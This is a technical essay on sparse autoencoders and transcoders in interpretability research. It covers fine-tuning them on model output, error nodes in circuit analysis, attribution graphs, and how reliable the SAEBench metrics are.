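Changing the model is a problem for interpretability, because the researcher wanted to understand the original. Chen and colleagues accept that this rules out their method for some purposes, but they argue that splicing in an SAE already alters the model, and that the adapters bring its predictions closer to the original's. The adapters also moved the activations after the SAE slightly closer to the original ones, so they don't seem to produce the right output through different computations, as purely end-to-end SAEs might.

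The reply works if the spliced model only has to behave like the original, but it is less convincing if the aim is to find out how the original works. An adapter could use the information the SAE kept to estimate what the SAE dropped, a step the original model never performs. Chen and colleagues did not test whether studying adapted models gives a more faithful account of the original's computation.

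Another problem is that adapters placed before the SAE change the SAE's input activations, so a latent's activity in the adapted model is slightly different from its activity in the original. In one test on Gemma 2 2B with the same SAE, the best single latent for recognising a concept was right 76.0% of the time with adapters and 73.2% without them.

### Fine-tuning the autoencoder

Karvonen leaves the language model alone and fine-tunes the SAE. Training uses squared error on stored activations until the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5% to 10% of a typical training run. For those tokens, the loss is

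*L* = ½(MSE + α KL), where α = MSE/(KL + 10⁻⁸).

The code recalculates α for every batch, and the tiny constant only prevents division by zero. The two terms need balancing because squared error depends on the scale of the activations. In Karvonen's experiments, the squared error was 50 to 1,000 times as large as the KL divergence.

Suppose a batch has a squared error of 200 and a KL divergence of 0.5. Then α is 200 / 0.5 = 400, and the loss is ½(200 + 400 × 0.5) = 200, the same as the squared error alone. With α held at 400, a 10% reduction in either the squared error or the KL divergence lowers the loss by 10. If the next batch has a squared error of 180 and a KL divergence of 0.3, α becomes 600 and the loss is 180.

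The optimiser has to treat α as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise, α KL would have the same gradient as the squared error, and the KL divergence would not affect training.

Because the total loss keeps the scale of the original loss, the learning rate and any sparsity penalty can mostly carry over from the first phase. For ReLU SAEs, L0 still drifted a little, so Karvonen raised or lowered the sparsity penalty by 0.1% at each step to hold L0 steady. Hu and colleagues had chosen the coefficients for their reasoning-model transcoders by hand so that all the loss terms were roughly similar in size.

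Including the squared-error term in fine-tuning does not seem to make predictions worse. Fine-tuning on KL divergence alone gave almost the same loss on new text but a much higher squared error.

Karvonen tested the method on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, where it reduced the loss increase from splicing in SAE reconstructions by 20% to 50%. To compare it with full end-to-end training, he trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The end-to-end SAEs used the combined loss throughout, while the fine-tuned ones used it only for the last 5% of training.

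On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 latents, the short fine-tune matched or beat end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active latents. At 160, the SAE trained only on squared error already did as well as the end-to-end SAE, and fine-tuning improved it further. At 20, the fine-tuned SAE did worse than the end-to-end SAE and had not converged by the end of its 25-million-token fine-tune. Karvonen suggests that such sparse SAEs need more data or a different learning rate. On Pythia 160M, tested only with 80 active latents out of 16,000, fine-tuning was slightly better than end-to-end training.

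Fine-tuning took about half as long as full end-to-end training in these experiments. The difference was not larger because Karvonen trained each SAE separately and ran the whole model even during the squared-error phase. The data order was also fixed, so local training did not get its usual benefit from shuffling. However, Karvonen did not tune the learning rate separately for end-to-end training, which might have made that method look worse.

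Fine-tuning the SAE also lowered the loss slightly more than adding adapters to every layer of the language model, and much more than adding them only after the SAE. These adapters had rank 16, but Chen and colleagues used rank 64 for their timing comparison and found that a higher rank reliably lowered the loss. The small difference between fine-tuning the SAE and adapting every layer might therefore disappear at a higher rank.

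### Do the repairs correct the same error?

Karvonen argues that training on squared error leaves a common, easily corrected source of error, and that each of these methods removes it. The evidence comes from two experiments with a TopK SAE that had 65,000 latents, 80 of them active at a time, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

One experiment left the SAE unchanged, trained a small network after it, and added its output to the reconstruction. The network was either a low-rank linear map or a two-layer MLP, and each gave about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning the SAE. Adding either one to a fine-tuned SAE brought almost no further improvement, which suggests that the added networks and fine-tuning correct largely the same error.

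The linear map result is weaker evidence than the MLP result. Applying a linear map to a reconstruction is equivalent to changing the decoder, which fine-tuning can already do. Once fine-tuning has found a good decoder, a linear map has little left to improve, whatever caused the error. Changing the decoder cannot, in general, reproduce the MLP. Even so, both methods train on the same measure, and a small MLP may be unable to correct the harder errors that remain.

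In the other experiment, Karvonen restricted how much the SAE could change by applying LoRA to its own weights. A rank-2 update captured more than half of the benefit of a full fine-tune. The encoder and decoder have about 151 million weights each, while a rank-2 update to either has about 136,000 parameters. The decoder update can shift the latents' directions only within one shared plane. The encoder update can have more complicated effects, because a small shift in the encoder's outputs can change which latents are active.

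Results from other methods also suggest that the correction can be simple. Chen and colleagues adapted only the first layer after the SAE and got 88% of the improvement they got from adapting all the later layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only a subset of MLP neurons, which also changed the model's predictions a lot until they corrected the output with a single linear map. Discarding neurons may not affect the model in the same way as SAE error, though.

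None of these experiments identifies the source. Shrinkage can't be the only one, because fine-tuning also helps TopK SAEs. Massive activations are also unlikely to explain much. Karvonen's main model was Gemma 2 2B, and among the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, the two Gemma models were the least dominated by a single direction.

Squared error may give too little weight to the directions that matter most to the output, which could affect which latents the SAE learns, but this can't explain why a linear map after the SAE helps. Suppose the decoder minimises squared error for the latent values it receives. Each coordinate of the error is then uncorrelated with every latent value, as in any least-squares regression. Giving some coordinates more weight doesn't change the solution, because the decoder already predicts each coordinate of the activation as well as a linear function of the latents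 allows. If the sensitivity matrix F were the same for every token, the same decoder would also minimise **e**ᵀF**e**.

But F varies with context, which could leave room for improvement. Suppose a latent appears equally often in two contexts, and the ideal decoder weight for one coordinate is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Minimizing squared error gives a weight of 1.5. If the output is nine times as sensitive to that coordinate in the second context, the best weight is (1 × 1 + 9 × 2)/10 = 1.9. Summed over the two contexts, changing the weight from 1.5 to 1.9 reduces the sensitivity-weighted error from 2.5 to 0.9 but increases the squared error from 0.5 to 0.82.

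Errors that build up across token positions could be another source, since squared error treats each position separately. The SAE may also have been undertrained, in which case more training on squared error would help too. Continuing to train the same SAE on squared error, with the same tokens and learning-rate schedule, would show how much of the improvement comes from the KL term.

There is some evidence that fine-tuning can improve released SAEs without using the model's output. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) replaced the activation function of existing SAEs with a trainable ratio of two polynomials and fine-tuned the SAEs on squared error with a sparsity penalty. This took 4 to 25 minutes on a consumer GPU. At the same L0, the squared error and the loss increase from splicing in the reconstructions fell, including for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia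 160M. In a control on ReLU SAEs, most of the gain came from the new activation function rather than from further training.

The common-error hypothesis is therefore plausible, and the rank-2 result is its best support. But "easily correctable" describes only part of the loss increase, since fine-tuning removes just 20% to 50% of it. Some of the rest may come from missing features and from structure that a sparse code can't represent, and small changes to the weights would do little to fix either.

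The improvement is also uneven across tokens. With Chen and colleagues' adapters, the loss rose on 37% of tokens, and most changes in either direction were between 0.01 and 1 nat. A lower average loss therefore doesn't guarantee a better reconstruction on the prompt a researcher is studying.

### Use in public SAE suites

Google's Gemma Scope 2 adopted Karvonen's method, but only for what McDougall and colleagues call "a select few" of its SAEs. They add a setting β for the weight of the KL term:

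*L* = (MSE + αβ KL)/(1 + β)

This is Karvonen's loss when β = 1. The KL term makes up three quarters of the total when β = 3 and disappears when β = 0. The factor α is the same as in Karvonen's formula.

The Gemma 3 SAE release doesn't compare the fine-tuned SAEs with the originals, so it gives no evidence of how well fine-tuning works on Gemma 3. It plots the loss increase from splicing in the SAEs against L0 but doesn't list the values. As with earlier SAEs, those on the residual stream raised the loss most, although the fraction of variance unexplained was roughly the same at all three sites.

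The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. These are TopK SAEs with 50 or 100 active latents, trained on squared error plus a small extra loss that prevents dead latents. The training description includes no fine-tuning on the model's output and no figures for how much the model's loss rises when reconstructions replace its activations. The team also left activations with extreme norms out of training. In two of the models, these occurred mostly at the first token, so a splice test on those two models should probably keep the original activation at that position.

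One likely reason for the limited uptake is the number of SAEs in a release. Fine-tuning on the output requires running the language model separately for each SAE, so even at 25 million tokens per SAE, a release with hundreds of SAEs requires billions of tokens.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) also fine-tuned transcoders for a 135-million-parameter model on KL divergence and found that this can improve the model's performance with the transcoder in place.

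Published loss increases from splicing are easier to find for the original Gemma Scope, from 2024. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page on a website that hosts SAEs, reports that splicing a 16,000-latent SAE into layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B raises the loss from 2.94 to 3.05 nats, with a KL divergence of 0.10. If fine-tuning cut this 0.11-nat increase by 20% to 50%, about 0.06 to 0.09 nats would remain, and perplexity would still be 6% to 9% higher than in the intact model.

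## What the error does to circuit analysis and replacement models

A loss increase of a tenth of a nat may be acceptable to a researcher who only wants to know which latents are active at one layer. It is a bigger problem in circuit analysis, which traces how latents at one layer activate latents at later layers and eventually produce the output. This requires SAEs at many places in the model, and whatever one SAE fails to reconstruct is missing from every later step of the explanation.

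### Error nodes

One solution is to keep the SAE error in the model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write each activation as

**x** = **x̂** + **e**

and treat the latents and the error vector **e** as separate parts of the model's computation. A circuit is then a graph. Each node is either one latent or the whole error vector of one SAE, and each edge is the effect of one node on a later one. A node that holds an error vector is an error node. Because **x̂** and **e** add up to **x**, the full graph reproduces the original model's output exactly, however bad the SAE is. But an error node is a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions and no description. A researcher can measure how much it affects the output without knowing what it represents.

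To find the important nodes, Marks and colleagues compare pairs of texts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They choose a measure *m* of the model's behaviour, here the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's indirect effect is the change in *m* when the model runs on the first text but the node takes its value from the second. Measuring this directly would take a separate run for every node, so they estimate it by multiplying the change in the node's value by the average gradient of *m* at ten points between the two values. They keep the nodes with the largest effects.

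The error has to stay fixed when a latent changes. If the code recalculated **e** as **x** − **x̂** each time, lowering a latent would add to the error exactly what it removed from the reconstruction, and no latent would seem to have any effect.

### How much depends on the error nodes

Marks and colleagues tested this on Pythia 70M, with SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of all six layers. The SAEs left 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, for example after "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". They scored each circuit *C* by its faithfulness:

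faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m*(*M*) is the whole model's score, *m*(*C*) is the score with every node outside the circuit set to its average value, and *m*(∅) is the score with every node set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model.

Circuits of fewer than 100 latents and error nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The error nodes skew this comparison, because a single one can carry as much information as hundreds of neurons. Marks and colleagues therefore also tested removing the error nodes. Removing those on the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be, but removing those on the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

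The loss increases from splicing in one SAE at a time fit this pattern. They were 0.24 to 0.58 nats for the residual stream, 0.06 to 0.15 for MLP outputs and 0.01 to 0.05 for attention outputs. Over the last four layers, the only ones the faithfulness tests covered, the increases add up to 2.16 nats for the residual stream and 0.63 for MLP and attention outputs combined.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports the same result from a similar experiment on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. It examines a circuit for subject-verb agreement using Gemma Scope SAEs. Removing the error nodes on the residual stream destroyed the model's performance.

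The model's performance also depends on the latents. Marks and colleagues could eliminate it by removing a few latents while leaving every error node in place. When a behaviour needs both latents and error nodes, removing either can destroy it, so these tests can't measure what share of the effect comes from each. Marks and colleagues noticed that in circuits built with better SAEs, a smaller share of the total effect was attributed to error nodes, and they suggest using this share to measure SAE quality.

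The circuit they interpreted by hand for agreement across a relative clause had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. Its latents suggest a plausible algorithm, where some detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause, and later ones promote the matching verb form. But Shi and colleagues point out that this interpretable part depends on an uninterpreted remainder.

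### Splicing in several SAEs at once

Without error nodes, each SAE after the first receives an activation that earlier SAEs have distorted. Let **e**₁ be the first SAE's error, **e**₂ the second SAE's error on the input it actually receives, and J the matrix for how the layers between them transform a small error. The total error after the second SAE is about J**e**₁ + **e**₂.

Suppose that J leaves errors unchanged and that each SAE alone makes an error of length 1. The total depends on how the errors combine:

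- If both SAEs drop the same component, the second has nothing left to drop, and the squared error stays at 1.
- If the errors are perpendicular, the squared error is 1 + 1 = 2.
- If the errors point in the same direction and add up, the squared error is 2² = 4.

Ten SAEs together could have 1, 10 or 100 times the squared error of one, depending on how their errors combine. While errors are small, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the squared error, so ten SAEs that each add 0.1 nats alone could add 0.1, 1 or 10 nats together, although the approximation would fail well before 10 nats. Real layers can also amplify or dampen errors, and an SAE trained on intact activations may reconstruct distorted ones badly.

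Measurements on Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the errors compound. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that splicing in five residual-stream SAEs gave a loss of almost 10 nats. This is worse than a unigram model, which ignores the context and predicts each token from its overall frequency. Delisle and Tan measured the intact model's loss at 2.60 nats, though on different text. Even if each SAE alone added half a nat, adding those five increases to the intact model's loss would give only about 5 nats.

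Inserting seven SAEs gave a lower loss than inserting five, so the loss doesn't depend only on the number of SAEs. The two sets used different layers, and only the set of five included layer 30, near the end of the model. To avoid the increase in loss without changing the model, circuit researchers have usually kept the reconstruction errors as error nodes.

### Transcoders

SAEs also make circuit analysis harder because they describe the activations before and after an MLP layer, but not the computation in between. Because the MLP is nonlinear, the effect of an earlier latent on a later one can depend on everything else that is active.

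Transcoders avoid this by predicting the MLP's output directly from its input, so each active latent adds a fixed vector, scaled by the latent's value, to the residual stream.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), in which a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If **x**^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the latents **a**^ℓ and the predicted MLP output **ŷ**^ℓ are

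**a**^ℓ = JumpReLU(E^ℓ **x**^ℓ)

**ŷ**^ℓ = Σ D^(*k*→ℓ) **a**^*k*, summed over layers *k* ≤ ℓ,

where E^ℓ is the encoder at layer ℓ and D^(*k*→ℓ) is the decoder from layer *k* to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error of **ŷ**^ℓ, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Models often amplify the same information at many layers in a row, and a CLT can represent this with one latent where separate transcoders would need one per layer.

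Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

### Replacing every MLP layer

To test the CLT as a whole, Ameisen and colleagues used it to replace all 17 MLP layers of the research model (the model's first layer has no MLP) and left the attention layers running normally. The resulting model's most probable next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts.

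The evaluation used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial predictions. The replacement model got about half of these prompts right, compared with all of them for the original. The two models would probably agree more often on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens.

Small errors at each layer can produce a result like this. If each of 17 layers independently had a 4% chance of changing the top prediction, the prediction would stay the same about 50% of the time (0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50). Real errors aren't independent, because each layer of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads a residual stream altered by earlier reconstructions but was trained only on unaltered activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, still gives 50% as the figure for full replacement.

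### Making the replacement exact for one prompt

Because of this gap, Ameisen and colleagues trace circuits in a "local replacement model", built for a single prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, the denominators used in normalisation and the MLP outputs.
2. Run the CLT on the original activations and subtract its predictions from the MLP outputs. This gives an error vector for each layer and token position.
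3. Replace the MLP layers with the CLT, hold the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values, and add the error vectors back as constants.

The result matches every activation and output of the original model, but only on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same approach with ordinary transcoders, points out that the error terms are specific to the input.

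With the attention patterns and denominators fixed, the input to each latent's activation function is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Suppose the input is 5, of which 2 comes from another latent, 1 from a token's embedding and 2 from an error node. A researcher can trace the other latent's contribution back to its own causes, but can't do the same for the error node's contribution because the error node has no incoming edges. Ameisen and colleagues call the full set of nodes and contributions an attribution graph.

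Two scores measure how much of the graph avoids error nodes. Both use influence, which ignores the sign of each edge and rescales the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. The influence of a path is the product of its edges. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines the scores for selected groups of latents, and the same definitions work for a whole graph:

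- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens.
- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over nodes according to their influence on the output.

The research model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". For this prompt, the CLT graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

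The difference comes mostly from path length. If 80% of each node's input comes from sources other than error nodes, a path of *k* steps keeps about 0.8^*k* of its influence. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Those lengths give 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for separate transcoders. Both are close to the measured replacement scores, though some of the agreement must be luck because the prompts differ.

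Making a graph small enough to read also leaves more unexplained. The scores for a shortened graph count the deleted nodes as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

Publicly available tools can reach high scores on small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, using CLTs that explain 70% to 80% of the variance. These scores aren't clear evidence of progress over *Circuit Tracing*, which used different models and prompts. A replacement score of 0.8 also doesn't mean that full replacement would preserve 80% of the model's predictions, because the score is computed from a graph in which the error terms have already corrected every activation.

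### Where an exact graph can still be wrong

Adding the error back corrects the local model's activations, but the model may still respond incorrectly to a change. Suppose an MLP outputs 9 for an input of 3 and 16 for an input of 4, while its transcoder outputs 8 and 10. At an input of 3, the error node adds 1, so the local model correctly outputs 9. If a change earlier in the model raises the input to 4, the error node still adds 1, and the local model outputs 11 instead of 16.

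To measure this problem, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original and local models and compared the effects. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew substantially over further layers, and larger cross-layer transcoders were, if anything, slightly worse. The researchers suspect that holding the normalisation denominators constant causes much of the error in the size of the effects.

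The graphs were better at predicting which latents affect each other. Over 20 prompts, one latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the original model. This supports using the graphs to generate hypotheses, but a researcher would still need to test any mechanism in the original model.

Holding the attention patterns fixed can also leave out the main step of a computation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows information moving from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but not why the model attends to that word. No error node marks this omission, so a graph can have high scores and still fail to explain the behaviour.

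A change that improves the replacement score can also make the graph less faithful to the original model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from separate transcoders contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced this path to latents in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read and has fewer places for error to enter, but it hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other. If the original model works through such a chain, the CLT graph is less faithful to it.

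### A record of what is unknown, or a hiding place

Marks and colleagues defend error nodes as a principled way to separate what the latents explain from what the SAEs haven't yet captured. A graph with error nodes at least shows where the explanation is incomplete, whereas a graph of the spliced model would describe a model that performs worse, without showing what was missing.

One of their experiments also shows that a circuit can be useful despite its errors. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could rely on gender instead of profession. They found 67 important latents and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of its predictions that matched gender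 fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, where chance is 50%. The error nodes may still have contained information about gender, but the classifier made little use of it.

The opposing view is that unexplained nodes undermine the purpose of looking for an interpretable circuit. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* argues that newer methods have improved the latents but not our understanding of the error, some of which may be impossible to remove.

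Ameisen and colleagues give the best example for this view. They asked the model for password-stealing software, disguising the request with irregular capitals and scrambled letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the latents for refusal. They think this is because the prompt is unlike the CLT's training text. Unusual prompts like this may be the ones a safety researcher most wants to understand.

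Which view is right depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. For the classifier experiment, it was enough to find some latents that mattered and test the effect of removing them. It is much harder to show that a model did *not* use some piece of information, because that information could be in the error nodes.

Reducing the error would help with both kinds of claim. Karvonen expects the short fine-tune on the model's output to reduce the influence of error nodes and the risk of missing important signals.

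Another option is to build circuits from the model's own neurons, which reproduce each MLP's output exactly and so need no error nodes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that these circuits can also be small, in contrast to the earlier result on Pythia 70M. But neurons may be harder to interpret than latents, so a circuit could account for the whole computation and still consist largely of nodes that nobody can describe. When Marks and colleagues asked people to rate the interpretability of the units most important for verb agreement, neurons averaged 30 out of 100 and latents averaged 62.

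## Which measure of fidelity should count

Researchers judge SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations, how well they preserve the model's output, and how correct or useful their latents are. An SAE that does well on one measure can do badly on another, so the choice of measure can determine which SAE looks best.

### The case for each measure

Some researchers argue that an explanation of a model should account for what the model does, so a reconstruction error that doesn't affect the output isn't worth correcting. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a post from early 2024, made this case with an SAE on Pythia 70M. Replacing the activations at layer 2 with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, an increase in loss of 0.47 nats. Braun and colleagues went further and trained SAEs to preserve the model's output. In 2026, *Your SAE looks solved. Your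 model disagrees* recommended the loss after splicing as the primary test, because variance explained can improve while the model's predictions get worse.

The main argument for using reconstruction error is that it constrains how the model computes its output, which purely end-to-end SAEs may change. This is why Karvonen keeps squared error in the training loss. Squared error also penalizes the loss of information that the model isn't using for the next few tokens but might need later.

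Other researchers think neither measure is enough, because the aim is to find good latents. Some want each latent to match a feature the model uses, while others only want latents to be useful for a task, such as detecting a concept or changing the model's behaviour.

### How well fidelity predicts other measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared SAEs on eight measures. One of them, loss recovered, is the usual measure of output fidelity.

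| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How much of the loss the spliced model recovers, relative to zero ablation |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's description of a latent predicts which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether a simple classifier can detect a concept from one or a few latents |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general latent, such as "starts with S", fails on words that more specific latents have taken over |
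| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes knowledge of biology but leaves other knowledge intact |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing another, such as its language |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession |
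| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class and no others |

SAEBench covers more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. The SAEs have between 4,000 and 65,000 latents, and their L0 ranges from 20 to 1,000.

On Gemma, fidelity only partly predicted scores on the other measures. ReLU SAEs recovered the least loss and also scored worst on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. The ranking of the other designs depended on the measure. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents so that a small group has to roughly reconstruct the activations by itself, ranked fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered at an L0 below 100. But at an L0 between 40 and 200, they scored best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP.

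Widening the SAEs generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability, but it worsened absorption for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR for most. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that feature splitting in wider SAEs spreads a concept over many latents. The nested groups in a Matryoshka SAE make this less likely.

They conclude that good fidelity is necessary but not sufficient. The Matryoshka results are good evidence that it isn't sufficient, but there is less evidence that it is necessary, since ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best scores for detecting a concept from a single latent. The results may also depend on the model. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR didn't appear in Pythia 160M, perhaps because such a small model represents concepts like professions only weakly.

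### What training on the output does to the latents

Karvonen later ran the same benchmark on end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output. Their loss after splicing was similar to that of the comparison SAEs, but they scored notably lower on several measures, including RAVEL, absorption, TPP and SCR. Karvonen suggests that the end-to-end SAEs may have found fundamentally different features that preserve the output about equally well.

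Karvonen tested the short fine-tune on existing SAEs from the benchmark, using 15 million tokens, and found mixed effects. ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on SCR. TopK SAEs changed less, improving on SCR and TPP and getting worse on RAVEL and unlearning. ReLU SAEs may have had more to gain because they start with less accurate reconstructions, partly due to shrinkage.

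Karvonen suspects that some of the declines occur because training on the output can't use shuffled activations. The evidence for this is weak. Using batches 16 times larger, which should have reduced the problem, made no significant difference in fine-tuning TopK SAEs. In the comparison with end-to-end training, the SAEs trained on squared error also used unshuffled data.

Karvonen also suggests that the benchmark may give SAEs higher scores for finding tidy features than for finding the ones the model uses. If the model's own features are entangled, a more faithful SAE could score worse. This is a serious objection to tests such as sparse probing and absorption, which start from concepts that people chose. The model may have no single feature for "starts with S", and an SAE shouldn't get a lower score for failing to find one.

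The objection is weaker for RAVEL, which measures how the model's own answers change when the latents are changed. If the model relied on one feature for both a city's country and its language, any SAE would struggle to change one answer alone. SAEs trained on squared error separated such facts better than end-to-end SAEs did in the same model, so the model must represent them at least partly separately. This doesn't settle the matter, but there is also little direct evidence that end-to-end latents are closer to the model's own features. In GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim found that adding end-to-end latents to the activations affected the output no more than adding latents from SAEs trained on squared error.

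### How reliable the benchmark scores are

Some of these scores are too noisy to support the comparisons people base on them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested five SAEBench measures and a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. The last column below shows how far apart two single scores must be before this noise is unlikely to explain the difference (at the 95% level).

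| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents removed, a difference has to be almost as large as the score itself.

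TPP and SCR also have problems that averaging over seeds can't fix. Chanin scored four SAEs at intervals during training and found that with 500 latents removed, both scores fell as training went on. If the scores reliably measured SAE quality, this would mean that training makes an SAE worse.

To check the scores against known features, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 features and measured how closely the decoder directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing scores with 16 latents had a rank correlation of up to 0.87 with this match, depending on the type of concept. With ten latents removed, the correlation was −0.03 for TPP and 0.65 for SCR, but SCR's fell to −0.64 with 500 removed. Even with ten latents removed, a perfect SAE made from the true features got a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin advises against using TPP or SCR.

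Without TPP and SCR, Matryoshka SAEs lead on three measures instead of five. The fine-tuned ReLU SAEs look better, because their gains on probing and RAVEL remain while their decline on SCR no longer counts. The fine-tuned TopK SAEs look slightly worse, because only their declines remain. End-to-end SAEs still score lower on RAVEL and absorption, which is some evidence that training on the output leads to less useful latents, although Chanin did not audit absorption.

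Small differences between SAEs are hard to detect even with the better measures. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs three times each and calculated 34 scores. Only seven reliably distinguished differences between the designs from random variation between training runs. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, two came from the newer version of sparse probing, and one was RAVEL's disentanglement score.

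Squared error separated SAEs more clearly than any benchmark score did. But a precise measure can still give the wrong SAE a better score, as Chanin notes, because any repeatable calculation is precise, even an arbitrary one.

### When better reconstruction means worse latents

Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction accuracy against L0, and prefer the design that is more accurate at each L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that such plots can favour an SAE with the wrong latents. If an SAE's L0 is limited to less than the number of features present, it can reduce its error by mixing correlated features into one latent.

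For example, suppose two perpendicular features, A and B, each have a strength of 1 when present, and an SAE may use only one latent per token. A correct SAE has the directions (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. A mixed SAE has (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so its second direction contains some of A as well as B. Each SAE takes the dot product of the activation with each of its directions and keeps the larger value.

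| Features present | Share of tokens | Activation | Squared error, correct SAE | Mixed reconstruction | Squared error, mixed SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | (1, 1) | 1 | (0.84, 1.12) | 0.04 |
| A only | 10% | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| B only | 10% | (0, 1) | 0 | (0.48, 0.64) | 0.36 |
| Neither | 20% | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.60 | | 0.06 |

The mixed SAE has a tenth of the error because it is almost right on the most common kind of token, where the correct SAE has to leave out one feature. If each SAE could use two latents per token, the correct one would reconstruct everything exactly, but the mixed one still couldn't reconstruct B alone, because that would require a value of −0.75 for the first latent, and latent values can't be negative.

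Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect by training SAEs on artificial activations. The activations had 100 dimensions and contained 50 features with perpendicular directions. The features' occurrences were correlated, and an average of 11 were present at a time. With an L0 of 11, training recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features with the same L0 had an error of 4.88. With an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the SAE built from the true features, even though their latents barely resembled those features.

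Poor optimisation doesn't explain this. In a model with five features, two of them present on average, an SAE that started at the correct solution moved away from it during training when its L0 was set to 1.8. The latents for four of the features gained some of the fifth feature's direction if it tended to appear with them, and some of the opposite direction if it tended to be absent when they were present. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly include a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together.

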